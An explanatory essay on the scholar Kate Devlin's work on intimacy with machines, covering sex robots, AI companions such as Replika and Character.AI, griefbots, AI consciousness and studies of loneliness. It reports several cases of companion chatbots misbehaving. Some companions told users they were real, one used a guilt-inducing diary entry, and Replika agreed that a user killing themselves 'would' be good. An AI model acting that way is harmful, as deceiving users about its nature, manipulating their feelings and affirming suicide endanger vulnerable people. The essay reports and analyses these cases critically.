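# Kate Devlin on AI companions, chatbots and emotional attachment to machines

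## Devlin's work on intimacy and technology, from sex robots to chatbots

Kate Devlin is a computer scientist who studies intimacy between people and machines. Since 2024 she has been Professor of Artificial Intelligence and Society at King's College London. She became known for a book about sex robots, *Turned On: Science, Sex and Robots* (2018), and has since widened her work to include AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. Some, such as Replika and Character.AI, are made for that purpose. Others, such as ChatGPT, are general assistants that some people turn to for company. Broadly, Devlin holds that people's feelings for chatbots are real but chatbots cannot return them, that many users come to no harm, and that the companies selling these products have too much power. She developed much of this view while writing about sex robots, which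 barely existed at the time.

Devlin comes from County Down in Northern Ireland. She took her first degree, in archaeology, at Queen's University Belfast, then a master's there and a doctorate at Bristol in computer science. Her CV lists twelve years in the computing department at Goldsmiths, University of London, and a move in 2018 to Digital Humanities at King's. Her field is human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and respond to computers. Her training in archaeology has influenced that work. In Hogan's interview *Sex and Robots* (2019), she described the archaeological record as a history of societies reacting to new technology, from fire and grain storage to the plough. Devlin usually expects people to adapt, as someone who thinks on that scale tends to.

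According to her King's College London staff profile, *Kate Devlin*, she directs the university's Digital Futures Institute and leads the King's part of Responsible AI UK, a £31 million research programme on how AI should develop. She also sits on the board of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights and freedoms.

### The argument of Turned On

Devlin's book *Turned On* began with a pub conversation at a conference on cognitive systems, where she and some philosophers were discussing which human attributes engineers ought to build into a machine. They started with pain and empathy and eventually came to desire. The book came out in October 2018 and covers the history, engineering, ethics and law of sex robots, but Devlin described it as "about the relationship between intimacy and technology", a description reprinted in King's College London's *Senior lecturer Kate Devlin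 publishes new book Turned On* (2018).

The book's central claim is that people respond socially to anything that responds to them, even when they know nobody is there. AI and Faith's *Turned On*, a review that quotes the book at length, highlights Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal. In one study, care-home residents interacted more with Paro than with the home's dog, and more with each other when Paro was in the room. Devlin also reports the worry that Paro deceives people with dementia and takes away some of their dignity.

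She also insists that the machines understand nothing. A program can pick out a cat in a photograph without knowing what a cat is, because it has only learned which visual patterns go with the label. The reviewer concludes that Samantha, the operating system a man falls in love with in the film *Her*, is pure fantasy. Yet Devlin told Big Issue North's *Data dating* in 2018 that the film's love affair was "perfectly feasible". I don't think the two positions conflict. A conscious Samantha was out of reach, but on Devlin's account a man could fall in love with a talking program that wasn't conscious. In the same interview she said she was undecided about whether a machine could ever think for itself, and added that people might not recognise it if one did.

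The nearest thing to a sex robot that Devlin found was Harmony, made by Abyss Creations, a Californian manufacturer of silicone dolls that she visited in 2017. Harmony's animatronic head could blink, smile and talk, but the doll had no moving parts below the neck. The demonstration Devlin watched included some flirting, but she compared the chat to talking with a partner who has just come home from work. She expected such robots to remain a niche product and placed her hopes in technology that connects people or gives pleasure to those who go without it. Undark's *The Brave New World of Sex Robots* (2019) quotes her closing prediction of "a network of connected people".

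Devlin was already talking about companionship in her 2018 interviews. Speaking to Big Issue North about older people in nursing homes and people with certain mental health conditions, she said that new devices might be about intimacy or company and have nothing to do with sex. She answered the objection that human contact is better by saying that "there aren't enough humans to go around", and that a machine could fill a gap without replacing anybody. A year later, in Hidden Brain's *Unreal Sex*, she said that very few of the doll owners she had met were driven by sex. They wanted company, or an object to pose, photograph and care for.

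The interviews are decent evidence that companionship is a real motive, but they can't reliably show how common it is. The owners interviewed were those willing to talk to a sympathetic academic about a hobby that gets them mocked, and they had good reason to stress its gentler side. So did the manufacturers, who, as Devlin observed, market their dolls in the language of romance.

### The dispute over a ban

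Devlin's main opponent in these years was Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist at De Montfort University in Leicester, who launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. Richardson was responding to David Levy, whose book *Love and Sex with Robots* predicted that marriage between humans and robots would be acceptable by 2050. Levy used prostitution as a model for how people would relate to the machines.

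Richardson, in *The Asymmetrical ‘Relationship’*, accepts Levy's comparison but uses it to argue against him. She argues that in prostitution only the buyer counts as a person with wishes and feelings. He ignores what the seller feels, or invents feelings for her that suit him, and so has to suppress his empathy. In Richardson's view, a sex robot perfects that arrangement because it has no feelings to ignore. Building one therefore endorses treating people as things, and she expects it to reinforce the inequalities of the sex industry. She does not think robots would replace that industry, as Levy hoped they would. She points out that dolls and vibrators have been on sale for years, yet the share of men who reported ever having paid for sex rose from 5.6 per cent in 1990 to 8.8 per cent in 2000. Those figures are weak evidence against Levy, but they don't show whether owning a robot makes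 a man treat women worse.

Devlin replied within days, in a September 2015 article that Goldsmiths, her university, republished as *In defence of sex machines*. She accepted much of the criticism, agreeing that designers had given the machines a crude stereotype of a woman and that a discussion of gender in robotics was overdue. But she called a ban shortsighted, arguing that it would shut down that discussion before it had started and fix in place a narrow idea of what such a machine could be, though a robot need not be female or have a sex at all. Fear of a young technology, she wrote, is "a reason to shape it, not ban it". She later told Big Issue North, "There's no evidence base for a ban," and described the proposal to Hogan as "knee jerk moral policing", comparing it with old alarms about video games and violence.

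The evidence argument answers only half of Richardson's case. It is a fair response to the prediction that owners will go on to hurt real women, which nobody had shown. But the analogy with prostitution is a moral argument about rehearsing a relationship in which one party does not matter, and a shortage of crime statistics does not refute it. Devlin replied that the owners she met cherished their dolls, and that other people's private lives were not hers to judge. The first reply relies on the same self-selected owners as before, and the second does not address the moral argument. "No evidence of harm" is also weak reassurance when hardly anyone has done the research. Devlin seems to accept this in the case of child-like sex robots. She said no ethics committee would approve a study of them, and on this issue she sided with Richardson and wanted regulation.

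Devlin proposed changing who designs the technology and for whom. Sex robots, like smartphones too large for many women's hands, had been made "by men, for men". In 2016 and 2017 she ran hackathons, short events where teams build prototypes, and brought in artists, psychologists and musicians alongside the programmers. Hardly any of the prototypes looked like a person. They included inflatable tubes that squeeze the wearer like a hug, and a shawl whose sensors let someone in a virtual scene feel petals landing on the skin.

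Much of this debate applies to chatbots as well as robots. The argument "Shape it, don't ban it" never depended on the machine having a body, and neither did the complaint about male designers, which Devlin also made about voice assistants with female voices. Richardson's central objection applies just as well to chatbots, and perhaps better, because a chatbot answers at any hour and needs nothing in return. In *The Politics of Love*, Richardson now rejects "friend, companions or family robots and AI" as substitutes for human bonds. When the host of Hidden Brain asked whether a lover with no needs is good for anyone, Devlin suggested that designers could build some needs in. She granted that a few people would take things too far, and called herself "cautiously optimistic" about the rest. Her 2018 reassurance that hardly anyone would ever own a sex robot does not apply to chatbots.

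### From the doll to the app

She was right about the robots. In 2017 she described them to Wilton, in *Beyond sex robots*, as "mechanised sex dolls with some chatbot AI". During the Covid-19 lockdowns she told New Humanist that none was yet on sale. At about the same time, she opened her essay in *The Love Makers*, a collection of fiction and commentary, by stating that "there are no sex robots". She attributed their absence to practical problems. Walking, balancing and gripping are very hard to engineer, and an almost human face tends to repel people, an effect roboticists call the uncanny valley. Money was also short, because many investors refuse anything to do with sex.

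Abyss Creations sold Harmony's personality separately from the robot, as a phone app costing about $20. Users set how flirtatious, comforting or jokey the virtual girlfriend should be, and the software stored some of their likes and dislikes for later conversations. Devlin told Hogan in June 2019 that the company would "do much better" with the app than with the robot, because people would accept a virtual girlfriend more readily than a silicone one. In *The Love Makers* she asked whether an artificial companion needed a body at all. A virtual one is cheaper, easier to store and less likely to fall into the uncanny valley, and a Japanese firm, Gatebox, said it had already issued thousands of certificates to men who had "married" its holographic character. Her foresight had limits, though. When Hogan asked her about the future of sex technology, she predicted immersive wearables.

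*Relating with Social Robots*, Devlin's chapter in a 2024 handbook on robots in society, connects the two periods. It covers sex, love, intimacy, emotion, attachment and companionship, so sex is now one topic among six. She also states a premise that has underlain her work since *Turned On*: "Any study of our interaction with robots is really a study of ourselves." If that is right, findings about doll owners and care-home residents should tell us something about chatbot users, since the human being is the same in each case. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because a doll cannot reply, and what a machine says may change what its user feels.

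### How a companion chatbot works

The Harmony app could not hold a real conversation. By Devlin's account, it managed "an exchange of pleasantries". The general public gained access to a more conversational chatbot in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model.

A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, it receives a passage and calculates a probability for every word or piece of a word that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts billions of numerical settings to make the word that did follow more probable, and repeats this across a large part of the internet. Developers usually add a second stage, in which people compare sample replies and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. This turns a general text predictor into something that answers politely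 and, often, warmly.

To produce a reply, the model takes in the whole conversation so far, calculates the probabilities for the next word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a user writes that her dog died this morning. Messages like that usually draw sympathy in the text the model learned from, so the model is likely to produce words of sympathy. Her message stays in the conversation, so a reply twenty exchanges later can still refer to the dog, as long as the conversation fits within the amount of text the model can process at once. The model itself doesn't store any of the conversation after it ends.

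A companion app adds features that make a chatbot feel like a particular person. It has a persona, often just a written description of a name, a temperament and a relationship to the user, which the company's software inserts out of sight before every conversation. The software also saves facts, such as the name of the user's dog, and adds them to the text on later days. The app usually supplies an avatar, which is a picture or animated figure, and sometimes a voice. The company funds the app through subscriptions and often reserves some features for those who pay. Because the company controls all these parts, it can change the companion overnight, as Replika's users discovered in 2023.

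Byline Times' *There’s a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026), a July interview with Devlin, summarises her as thinking that relationships with AI companions "aren't particularly new". That seems right about the design, since Harmony's app already had an adjustable personality, a memory of sorts, a face and a price. The companions' fluency and the number of people involved are new.

Replika, which the San Francisco company Luka launched in 2017, gives each user a single companion to name, dress and talk to over months or years. Users can keep it as a friend or, if they pay, make it a romantic partner.

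Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022. It offers a vast catalogue of characters, most of them written by users and many based on celebrities or figures from fiction. People tend to move between characters.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites "millions of active users" for each of the two services and for XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot that was popular well before ChatGPT. Those figures come from reports dated 2021 to 2024, so they show rough scale rather than current numbers. When Devlin described Abyss Creations in 2019, it had fifteen people on its factory floor and took about four months to make a doll.

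## Why people become attached to machines that do not feel

Devlin gave her fullest explanation of attachment to chatbots in her July 2026 interview with Byline Times. Attachment here means a lasting emotional bond with something whose loss would cause distress. She argues, roughly, that people are social animals and respond socially to technology. They also project, attributing thoughts and feelings to things that may have none, as readers do with characters in novels. Unlike those characters, a chatbot answers back convincingly, so a person can have real feelings for a machine that feels nothing. Each step is plausible by itself, but Devlin relies on the comparison with fictional characters to reassure people, and it is an awkward one because a chatbot answers back.

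### Social responses to machines

Devlin told Byline Times that the desire for a relationship "probably is innate", and mentioned people who leave the radio or television on at home to hear human voices. Social responses to machines were already central to *Turned On*. In her later essay for *The Love Makers*, she wrote that a few kind words from a chatbot are enough to create a bond, and that people also show how social they are when they get furious at machines that tell them off.

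Some of the best support for this comes from machines that nobody designed to be likeable. Julie Carpenter, who researches how people relate to robots, spent several years studying US military bomb-disposal teams and wrote about them in the same book. Their robots looked like small tanks and did not respond to speech. The soldiers still named them after film stars and musicians, and voted on the names. One technician wrote to Carpenter about "Stacy 4", a robot he had named after his wife and lost in an explosion in Iraq in 2006. He cried and felt as if he had lost a family member.

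These cases show that people can become attached without any encouragement from the machine, but they don't explain why only some people become attached to chatbots. Devlin cited a finding by the UK's AI Safety Institute that 4 per cent of people in the country use chatbots for emotional purposes every day. As she said, that is millions of people, but if everyone has the same social instincts, something else must separate these users from the other 96 per cent.

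Devlin also told Byline Times that stories about building a perfect partner go back to ancient Greece, and she thinks human nature has changed little since. The best known is about Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with an ivory woman he has carved. In Ovid's version, he brings the statue shells and little birds, and worries that his fingers will bruise it. He keeps touching it to find out whether it is flesh, "not admitting it to be ivory". The myth is good evidence that the idea is old, but not that anyone in antiquity loved a statue. Ovid also avoids the problem that interests Devlin, attachment to something that does not feel, because Venus brings the statue to life and Pygmalion marries her.

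### Novels, celebrities and chatbots

Devlin mainly compares people attached to machines with fan fiction writers, who love certain characters so much that they invent new stories for them, and with people who have a crush on a celebrity. Both groups have parasocial relationships, which are one-sided bonds with someone or something that does not know them. King's College London's *Uncharted territory* (2026) reports that her colleague Chloé Locatelli made the same comparison at a Valentine's event in February 2026. When people call users of AI companions strange, Locatelli asks them to remember how strongly they have felt about a character in a film or a book.

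A reader who cries at a murder in a novel knows that nobody has died, but she suspends her disbelief while she reads. Devlin said that people have long treated technology this way, and that many users of AI companions know the AI isn't real and are happy to live with it as if it were.

The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* summarises Tom Roberts's fuller version of the idea. He sees a chatbot as a fictional character that the user talks to in real time. This would explain why people confide in a chatbot for months and then wipe its memory without much guilt, and why they don't worry that it gets bored while they are away.

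That sounds right for casual users, but less so for attached ones. *Deco* (2026) describes an app that gives a person's soft toy a chatbot personality. One participant felt guilty when she saw the toy alone on the bed. She told herself it was just an object, but then an entry in the companion's diary read "she didn't come find me today". Some of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) felt morally responsible for their companions, whether or not they thought the companions really had humanlike abilities.

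A novel also doesn't adapt to its reader or remember her. Mr Darcy is the same for everyone who opens *Pride and Prejudice*, and he never asks a reader how her hospital appointment went. A celebrity could reply to a fan but hardly ever does. Roberts accepts that chatbots, unlike older fictions, are interactive and have no author in the traditional sense. He adds that they mix the real with the imaginary, so a likeable character may persuade someone of something false about the real world.

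Devlin accepts the difference too. She called the talking back "the new part" and expected it to have "profound implications" for how people interact with technology. Yet later in the interview she said that a relationship with an AI companion was "not much different from having that relationship with a fictional character". It is hard to hold both views strongly. If conversation makes chatbots unlike anything before them, people's long history of loving characters in novels doesn't tell us much about whether loving a chatbot is safe. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, reach a similar conclusion about the philosophical view that these conversations are games of make-believe. They find the comparison illuminating but don't think it settles worries about dependency, exploitation or delusion.

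The word "projection" also makes the user sound solely responsible for the attachment. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), many participants reported that their companions claimed to be real. One companion told a user that its existence "was simply the truth". In Loughborough University's *The ‘illusion’ of social AI*, Simone Natale, whose team there studies how such systems imitate social life, says that they "don't feel, but they are designed to make us feel". Companions that claim to be real also differ from fiction, since novelists don't write to each reader insisting that the heroine is alive and in love with him.

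### "My one is real"

Devlin told Byline Times that people had started telling her, "I know it's not real, but my one is real," which she had "never seen before". Knowing that a companion isn't real is part of ordinary suspended disbelief, but these people seem to make an exception for their own.

Some of these people probably mean that the relationship is real, whatever the companion is. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) quotes a user who, as part of the game, scolds an AI partner for making promises that the user knows software can't keep. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, quotes a member who writes, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." Many members embrace the contradiction. In *Deco*, 16 of 17 participants knew that their companion was an AI system but still experienced it as alive. One of them placed it in "another dimension",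 where it could be both.

Others seem to mean it literally. About half of the Replika users in *Digital Companionship* believed their companion had genuine humanlike qualities, while the rest were torn. One man who expressed love for his Replika said he was "not ready" to believe it had thoughts and emotions. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes young adults who, as they became more attached, began to wonder whether their companion might one day enter the physical world or meet them in another one. The Meetup listing for a talk by Devlin mentions people who are convinced the love is "a two-way thing" even though they admit their companion is software.

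If users literally believe that their companions have feelings, Devlin's point about projection still holds, because a person can project feelings onto a machine and believe they are real. But that person is no longer suspending disbelief, so the comparison with fiction is much less reassuring. A reader can close the book and remember that none of it happened, which is harder for someone who thinks her companion really is waiting for her.

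Nobody knows how common this belief is. Devlin pointed out that companies don't share their data, so researchers have to rely on forums and users' own reports. The forum studied in *My Boyfriend is AI* bans discussion of whether AI is sentient, which gives believers a reason to keep quiet there. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that people's general beliefs about AI consciousness shifted after a month of exposure to chatbots. Participants also came to see a chatbot that sought a relationship with them as relatively more of a friend than a tool.

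A small experiment suggests that believing a machine has a mind affects people's bond with it. For *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people in public places to chat with a Replika companion called Jackie for 15 minutes. Beforehand, half read that Jackie's warmth came from a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that there was no mind or emotion behind it. The first group saw more potential for a bond with Jackie, meaning feeling close and in step, although both groups' averages were below the midpoint of the scale. The description made no clear difference to whether people thought Jackie could inspire or improve them. Participants who already believed that AI could feel also saw more potential for a bond.

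The result is tentative. The descriptions only weakly changed what people thought about Jackie's mind, and only two participants regularly used an AI companion, so Banks and Li measured first impressions rather than attachment. Still, the result partly fits Devlin's account. She told Byline Times that a chatbot doesn't need to feel anything, because "we act as if it does". If the experiment is right, people bond more readily when they also partly believe that it feels something.

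### A social category of its own

Carpenter doubts that human relationships are the right model for people's attachment to machines. The technician who cried over Stacy 4 as if it were a relative had still used it as equipment. He told her he would send a robot into any danger and would make the same decisions again. Carpenter concluded in *The Love Makers* that the robot belonged to a social category of its own, and she expected people to place other robots in new categories too. By the same reasoning, someone who treats a chatbot as a husband has misunderstood the kind of relationship she is in, even if her affection is genuine.

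Devlin partly agrees. In the same book she wrote that a relationship with a machine need not replace a human one and could be "something new in its own right". But she also thought that some people might find it sufficient, or even superior, and in 2026 she was still explaining such relationships by comparing them to those with novels and celebrities. Carpenter's view seems more useful, because a chatbot resembles a character in some ways and a partner in others, and users can't tell from either comparison what to expect from it.

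There are still few norms for this new category, though. The soldiers agreed among themselves, without much discussion, on how to behave around the robots. A Replika user is often alone with the product, which the company has already presented to her as a friend and romantic partner. Carpenter now puts more emphasis on this kind of design on her website. She says that generative AI deepens old parasocial habits and nudges people into emotional routines that feel natural, although the system can't reciprocate.

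### Whether the machine feels anything

Hardly anyone disputes that users' feelings are real. When the Soulmate app closed in 2023, a user called Mike lost his companion, Anne. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes him as saying, "My heart is broken." People disagree about whether the chatbot feels anything in return. Devlin told Byline Times that there was "no sentience, no consciousness in that model", because it only predicts ways to sound like a convincing human.

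Most experts have agreed with Devlin that existing systems do not feel. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2020 survey in which 82 per cent of philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that current AI was conscious, and 3 per cent accepted or leaned towards it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 1 per cent for the chance that AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024, rising to 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100.

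Berg (2025) argues in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that it is no longer tenable to dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious. In May 2026, the biologist Richard Dawkins suggested that Anthropic's chatbot Claude might be conscious, as ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026) reports. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) is more cautious. Researchers disagree about what consciousness depends on, so there is significant uncertainty about whether any AI has it and how anyone could tell. Devlin's argument from word prediction doesn't remove that uncertainty. A functionalist, who thinks that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, could accept her description of the mechanism and still ask whether it amounts to a mind.

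Devlin's account of attachment would still hold if chatbots turned out to be conscious. Soldiers grew fond of remote-controlled machines, and fans fall for celebrities who are conscious but have never heard of them. In both cases the attachment depends on what people see and imagine, since they have no access to anyone's inner life but their own. If a chatbot were conscious, Devlin would have to give up the claim that it can't return its users' feelings, and users and companies might owe it something. But it might still say "I love you" without feeling love.

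### Love from a machine, but not art

Devlin noticed a puzzle in her own account, telling Byline Times that people can feel a connection with an AI companion but not with art or writing made by AI. Her explanation was that people want to feel connected to the human behind a work, and AI work has no human behind it. But an AI companion has no human behind it either, so this doesn't yet explain why people can feel connected to one.

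The people who object to AI-written content and the people who become attached to chatbots may be mostly different. Devlin mentioned Reddit users who vote down answers obviously copied from a chatbot, and nothing suggests that these users have AI companions. Deception probably matters too. People's attitudes change when they find out that AI made something, but someone who opens Replika already knows it is a chatbot. She might be just as angry if a man she had met online turned out to be one.

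People also want different things from songs and AI companions. A song about heartbreak moves listeners partly because they believe the singer has been through it. A user who tells a companion about a bad day may mainly want attention, and software can provide something close to that without having lived through anything. But this difference disappears when the companion says "I love you", because those words are worth little if nobody means them. Perhaps this is where "my one is real" comes from. A user who wants the love to be genuine, as a listener wants the heartbreak to be, has a motive to believe that somebody is there.

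### Griefbots

A griefbot is a chatbot built from a dead person's messages and recordings to imitate that person. It is a hard case for Devlin's account because the user's attachment began with a human being, who may have returned it. Unlike a Replika companion, a griefbot is meant to resemble a particular person, and it can portray that person inaccurately.

In autumn 2025, Devlin wrote about griefbots in Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?*, beginning with two precedents. In Greek myth, Laodameia commissioned an exact wax likeness of her husband Protesilaus after he died at Troy. Her father, afraid that it was prolonging her grief, burned it after she was caught in bed with it, and she killed herself. The second precedent, which Devlin takes from the American scholar Alexis Elder, is a ritual described by the Confucian philosopher Xunzi in the third century BCE. Someone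 impersonated the dead person so that the family could be with them once more. The difference seems important because an app provides something closer to Laodameia's copy, which she kept and turned to alone, than to a shared ritual that came to an end.

Devlin reports that outsiders tend to find griefbots distasteful, but that people who have used them are "surprisingly positive". She cites a 2023 Guardian article in which users described comfort and a sense of closure. That is encouraging, but users who agree to talk to a newspaper may not be typical, and we can't tell from the article how they would have grieved without a griefbot.

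Devlin's main concern is consent. A dead person can't approve an AI imitation, so whoever builds it is "literally putting words in someone's mouth". The parents of Joaquin Oliver, who died in a school shooting in Florida in 2018, created an AI version of him to campaign for gun reform. In India in 2024, a deepfake video showed the dead daughter of the Tamil Tigers' founder urging Tamils to fight for freedom. Devlin notes that neither could have agreed to this, because the technology did not exist when they died. Oliver's parents may well have known what he would have wanted, but people who don't know or don't care can use the same technique just as effectively.

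Even a well-meant griefbot may misrepresent the person it imitates. The language models behind these products have moderation rules that limit their output, and Devlin warns that these could water down a dead person's views. A grandfather who swore and held unfashionable political views might be recreated as polite and agreeable. His family might prefer that version, but it would be odd to call its words his. Users can sometimes tell the difference. Discussing the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back" on the Plutopia News Network podcast in early 2026, Devlin said that the widow's replacement husband fails because "she doesn't feel it's really him".

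In *The Love Makers*, Devlin defended unconventional relationships by asking what the objection could be if they cause "no harm to anyone". The dead person a griefbot imitates may have grounds to object but cannot do so. Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be harmed, and Devlin leaves that question open. People who plan ahead can at least give consent. HereAfterAI, one of the products she describes, lets people record their own thoughts and decide who may hear them. Another company, DeepBrain AI, says it can build an avatar from a single photograph and ten seconds of someone's voice, which a family could supply without having asked that person.

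## When an AI companion helps and when it harms

Devlin judges an AI companion by its effect on the user's life, not by whether it loves the user back or whether outsiders find the relationship embarrassing. She told Byline Times in July 2026 that she saw nothing wrong with someone finding "some genuine happiness" with one, but that it "becomes damaging if it's harming their lives every day". The test is attractive but harder to apply than it looks, because someone can enjoy a habit every evening while it gradually reduces the time she spends with friends, and she may not notice.

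### Who the users are

In Wired in October 2025, Devlin disputed that users of AI companions are mainly lonely straight men. She pointed to the women on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and said online hostility from men was one reason for turning to a chatbot.

Surveys mostly support her. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions*. Of these users, 48 per cent were men, 47 per cent were women and 59 per cent had a romantic partner. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, described in Scientific American, only 12 per cent said they had come to the apps to cope with loneliness. People choose whether to answer such surveys, so the percentages are rough. The women on the forum are not typical either. Of the Character.AI users who were still talking to chatbots a year later,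 fewer than 4 per cent described one as a romantic or intimate partner.

Devlin also has doubts about the "loneliness epidemic". She told Byline Times that the answer depends on how researchers ask the question, and that it would be unfair to class people as lonely because their friends are online. She was often lonely growing up in a Northern Irish village without internet access, and wishes she had had online friends then. Her criticism applies to Zhang and colleagues' measure of human contact, which counted only time spent with people in person, but not to most of the trials described below, which used questionnaires about how lonely people feel.

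### Deaths as "edge" cases

Several families have lost someone who had been confiding in a chatbot. The best-known case is that of Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager who died by suicide in 2024 after talking to a Character.AI bot. Devlin called suicides linked to chatbots rare "edge" cases, but added that they "absolutely should not" be dismissed and that something had to be done about them. She said ChatGPT had up to a billion regular users, and apps such as Replika and Character.AI perhaps 20 to 30 million, so millions of people must be using them without problems.

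That is very likely true, but it doesn't show how many people do have problems. Newspapers may report a death, but nobody records a case when a man gradually stops seeing his friends. Devlin's own test is whether daily life is harmed, and that must be far more common than death. A billion is also the wrong number to divide by, because most people use ChatGPT for work and information.

Her figure for emotional use is more relevant, and it is accurate. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, includes a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census. In the previous year, 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. The UK has roughly 55 million adults, so 4 per cent is about 2.2 million people, and Devlin's "millions" is just about right.

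However, the estimate rests on only about 80 daily users, and sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between 3 and 5 per cent. Kirk and colleagues, who report the same survey, surveyed people who had joined a trial that involved talking to a chatbot, and these people may be keener on AI than others. Most of those who used AI for emotional purposes had turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent of them had used a purpose-built companion.

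OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides the nearest thing to a count of people at risk. It reports that about 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million, which makes that about 1.2 million people every week. OpenAI gave the same percentage for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so that is also about 1.2 million people. The two groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

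The count could be badly wrong. OpenAI says that these conversations are hard to detect and that its system raises some false alarms. Because real cases are so rare, even a small error rate could greatly distort the count. If the system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would produce 800,000 false cases a week.

The count also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of those 1.2 million would have been suicidal anyway, and talking may have helped some of them. The effect depends a lot on what the chatbot replies. Scientific American describes a study by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, of nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 about Replika and mental health. Many users said the app made them feel less alone. But when one asked whether it would be a good thing if they killed themselves, Replika answered, "it would, yes". Replika's maker has since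 said it retrained its models to respond more safely.

Replies like that are the main weakness in the edge-case argument. A harm's rarity is a poor excuse for a company that could prevent it. OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and scored 91 per cent of its updated model's answers as acceptable, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Those rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, and OpenAI scored the answers itself. Even so, the improvement suggests that some of the bad answers were avoidable.

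### Short-term comfort

The best evidence for Devlin's optimism comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a set of six studies led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard. Two looked for signs of loneliness in users' conversations and app reviews, and the other four were experiments. In one, people rated their loneliness before and after a single session with an AI companion, and in another they did so over seven days, alongside a comparison group. Loneliness fell in both. A third compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a chatbot that could do only basic tasks. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. The last measured loneliness only afterwards, in case asking beforehand influenced people's answers, and still found the effect.

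The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that companions relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. That is impressive for software, but it is a modest standard, since few people would expect a pleasant chat with a stranger to leave them less lonely a month later.

Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, ran a slightly longer trial. She asked people who had never used an AI companion to use one for three weeks, while a control group played word puzzles. The trial was still running when Scientific American reported on it in May 2025, but she had found no signs of dependency and some gain in self-esteem. Her participants used a companion because a researcher asked them to, so they may differ from people who seek one out.

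### Trials lasting a month

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, participants ended the month very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Since everyone in the trial had a chatbot, something else, such as the time of year, could have caused either change.

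The people who spent the most time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier levels of each. Participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or people having a lonely month may have talked more.

Voice users ended up less lonely than text users when the researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. But the voices themselves led people to talk for longer, so this comparison partly undoes the random assignment. Participants also used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a Replika.

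Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warmer chatbot is better for people. They adjusted the internal workings of one language model to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to friendly and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation.

At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The friendlier versions also left people about 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month. Kirk and colleagues describe this pattern as wanting something more while liking it less. Four weeks of conversations brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. This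 outcome falls short of the happiness Devlin has in mind, though it isn't clearly damage by her standard.

### Less time with other people

Zhang and colleagues' study is the only one of these to follow companion users for as long as a year. Of the 1,182 Character.AI users in their original survey, 439 responded again about twelve months later. People who used chatbots more intensively, confided in them more or treated them more as companions tended to spend less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others tended to have lower well-being.

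The link is weak. Researchers often express such results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. One standard deviation more chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time in person, and one standard deviation more time in person went with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a drop in well-being of roughly 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would notice in a single user. Zhang and colleagues also can't tell which came first, because they asked about time with other people only in the second survey. People who had lost touch with their friends may have turned to Character.AI. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them.

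In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots cause people to see less of each other. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and used a browser extension to block the websites. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.10 of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they could use AI again. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve.

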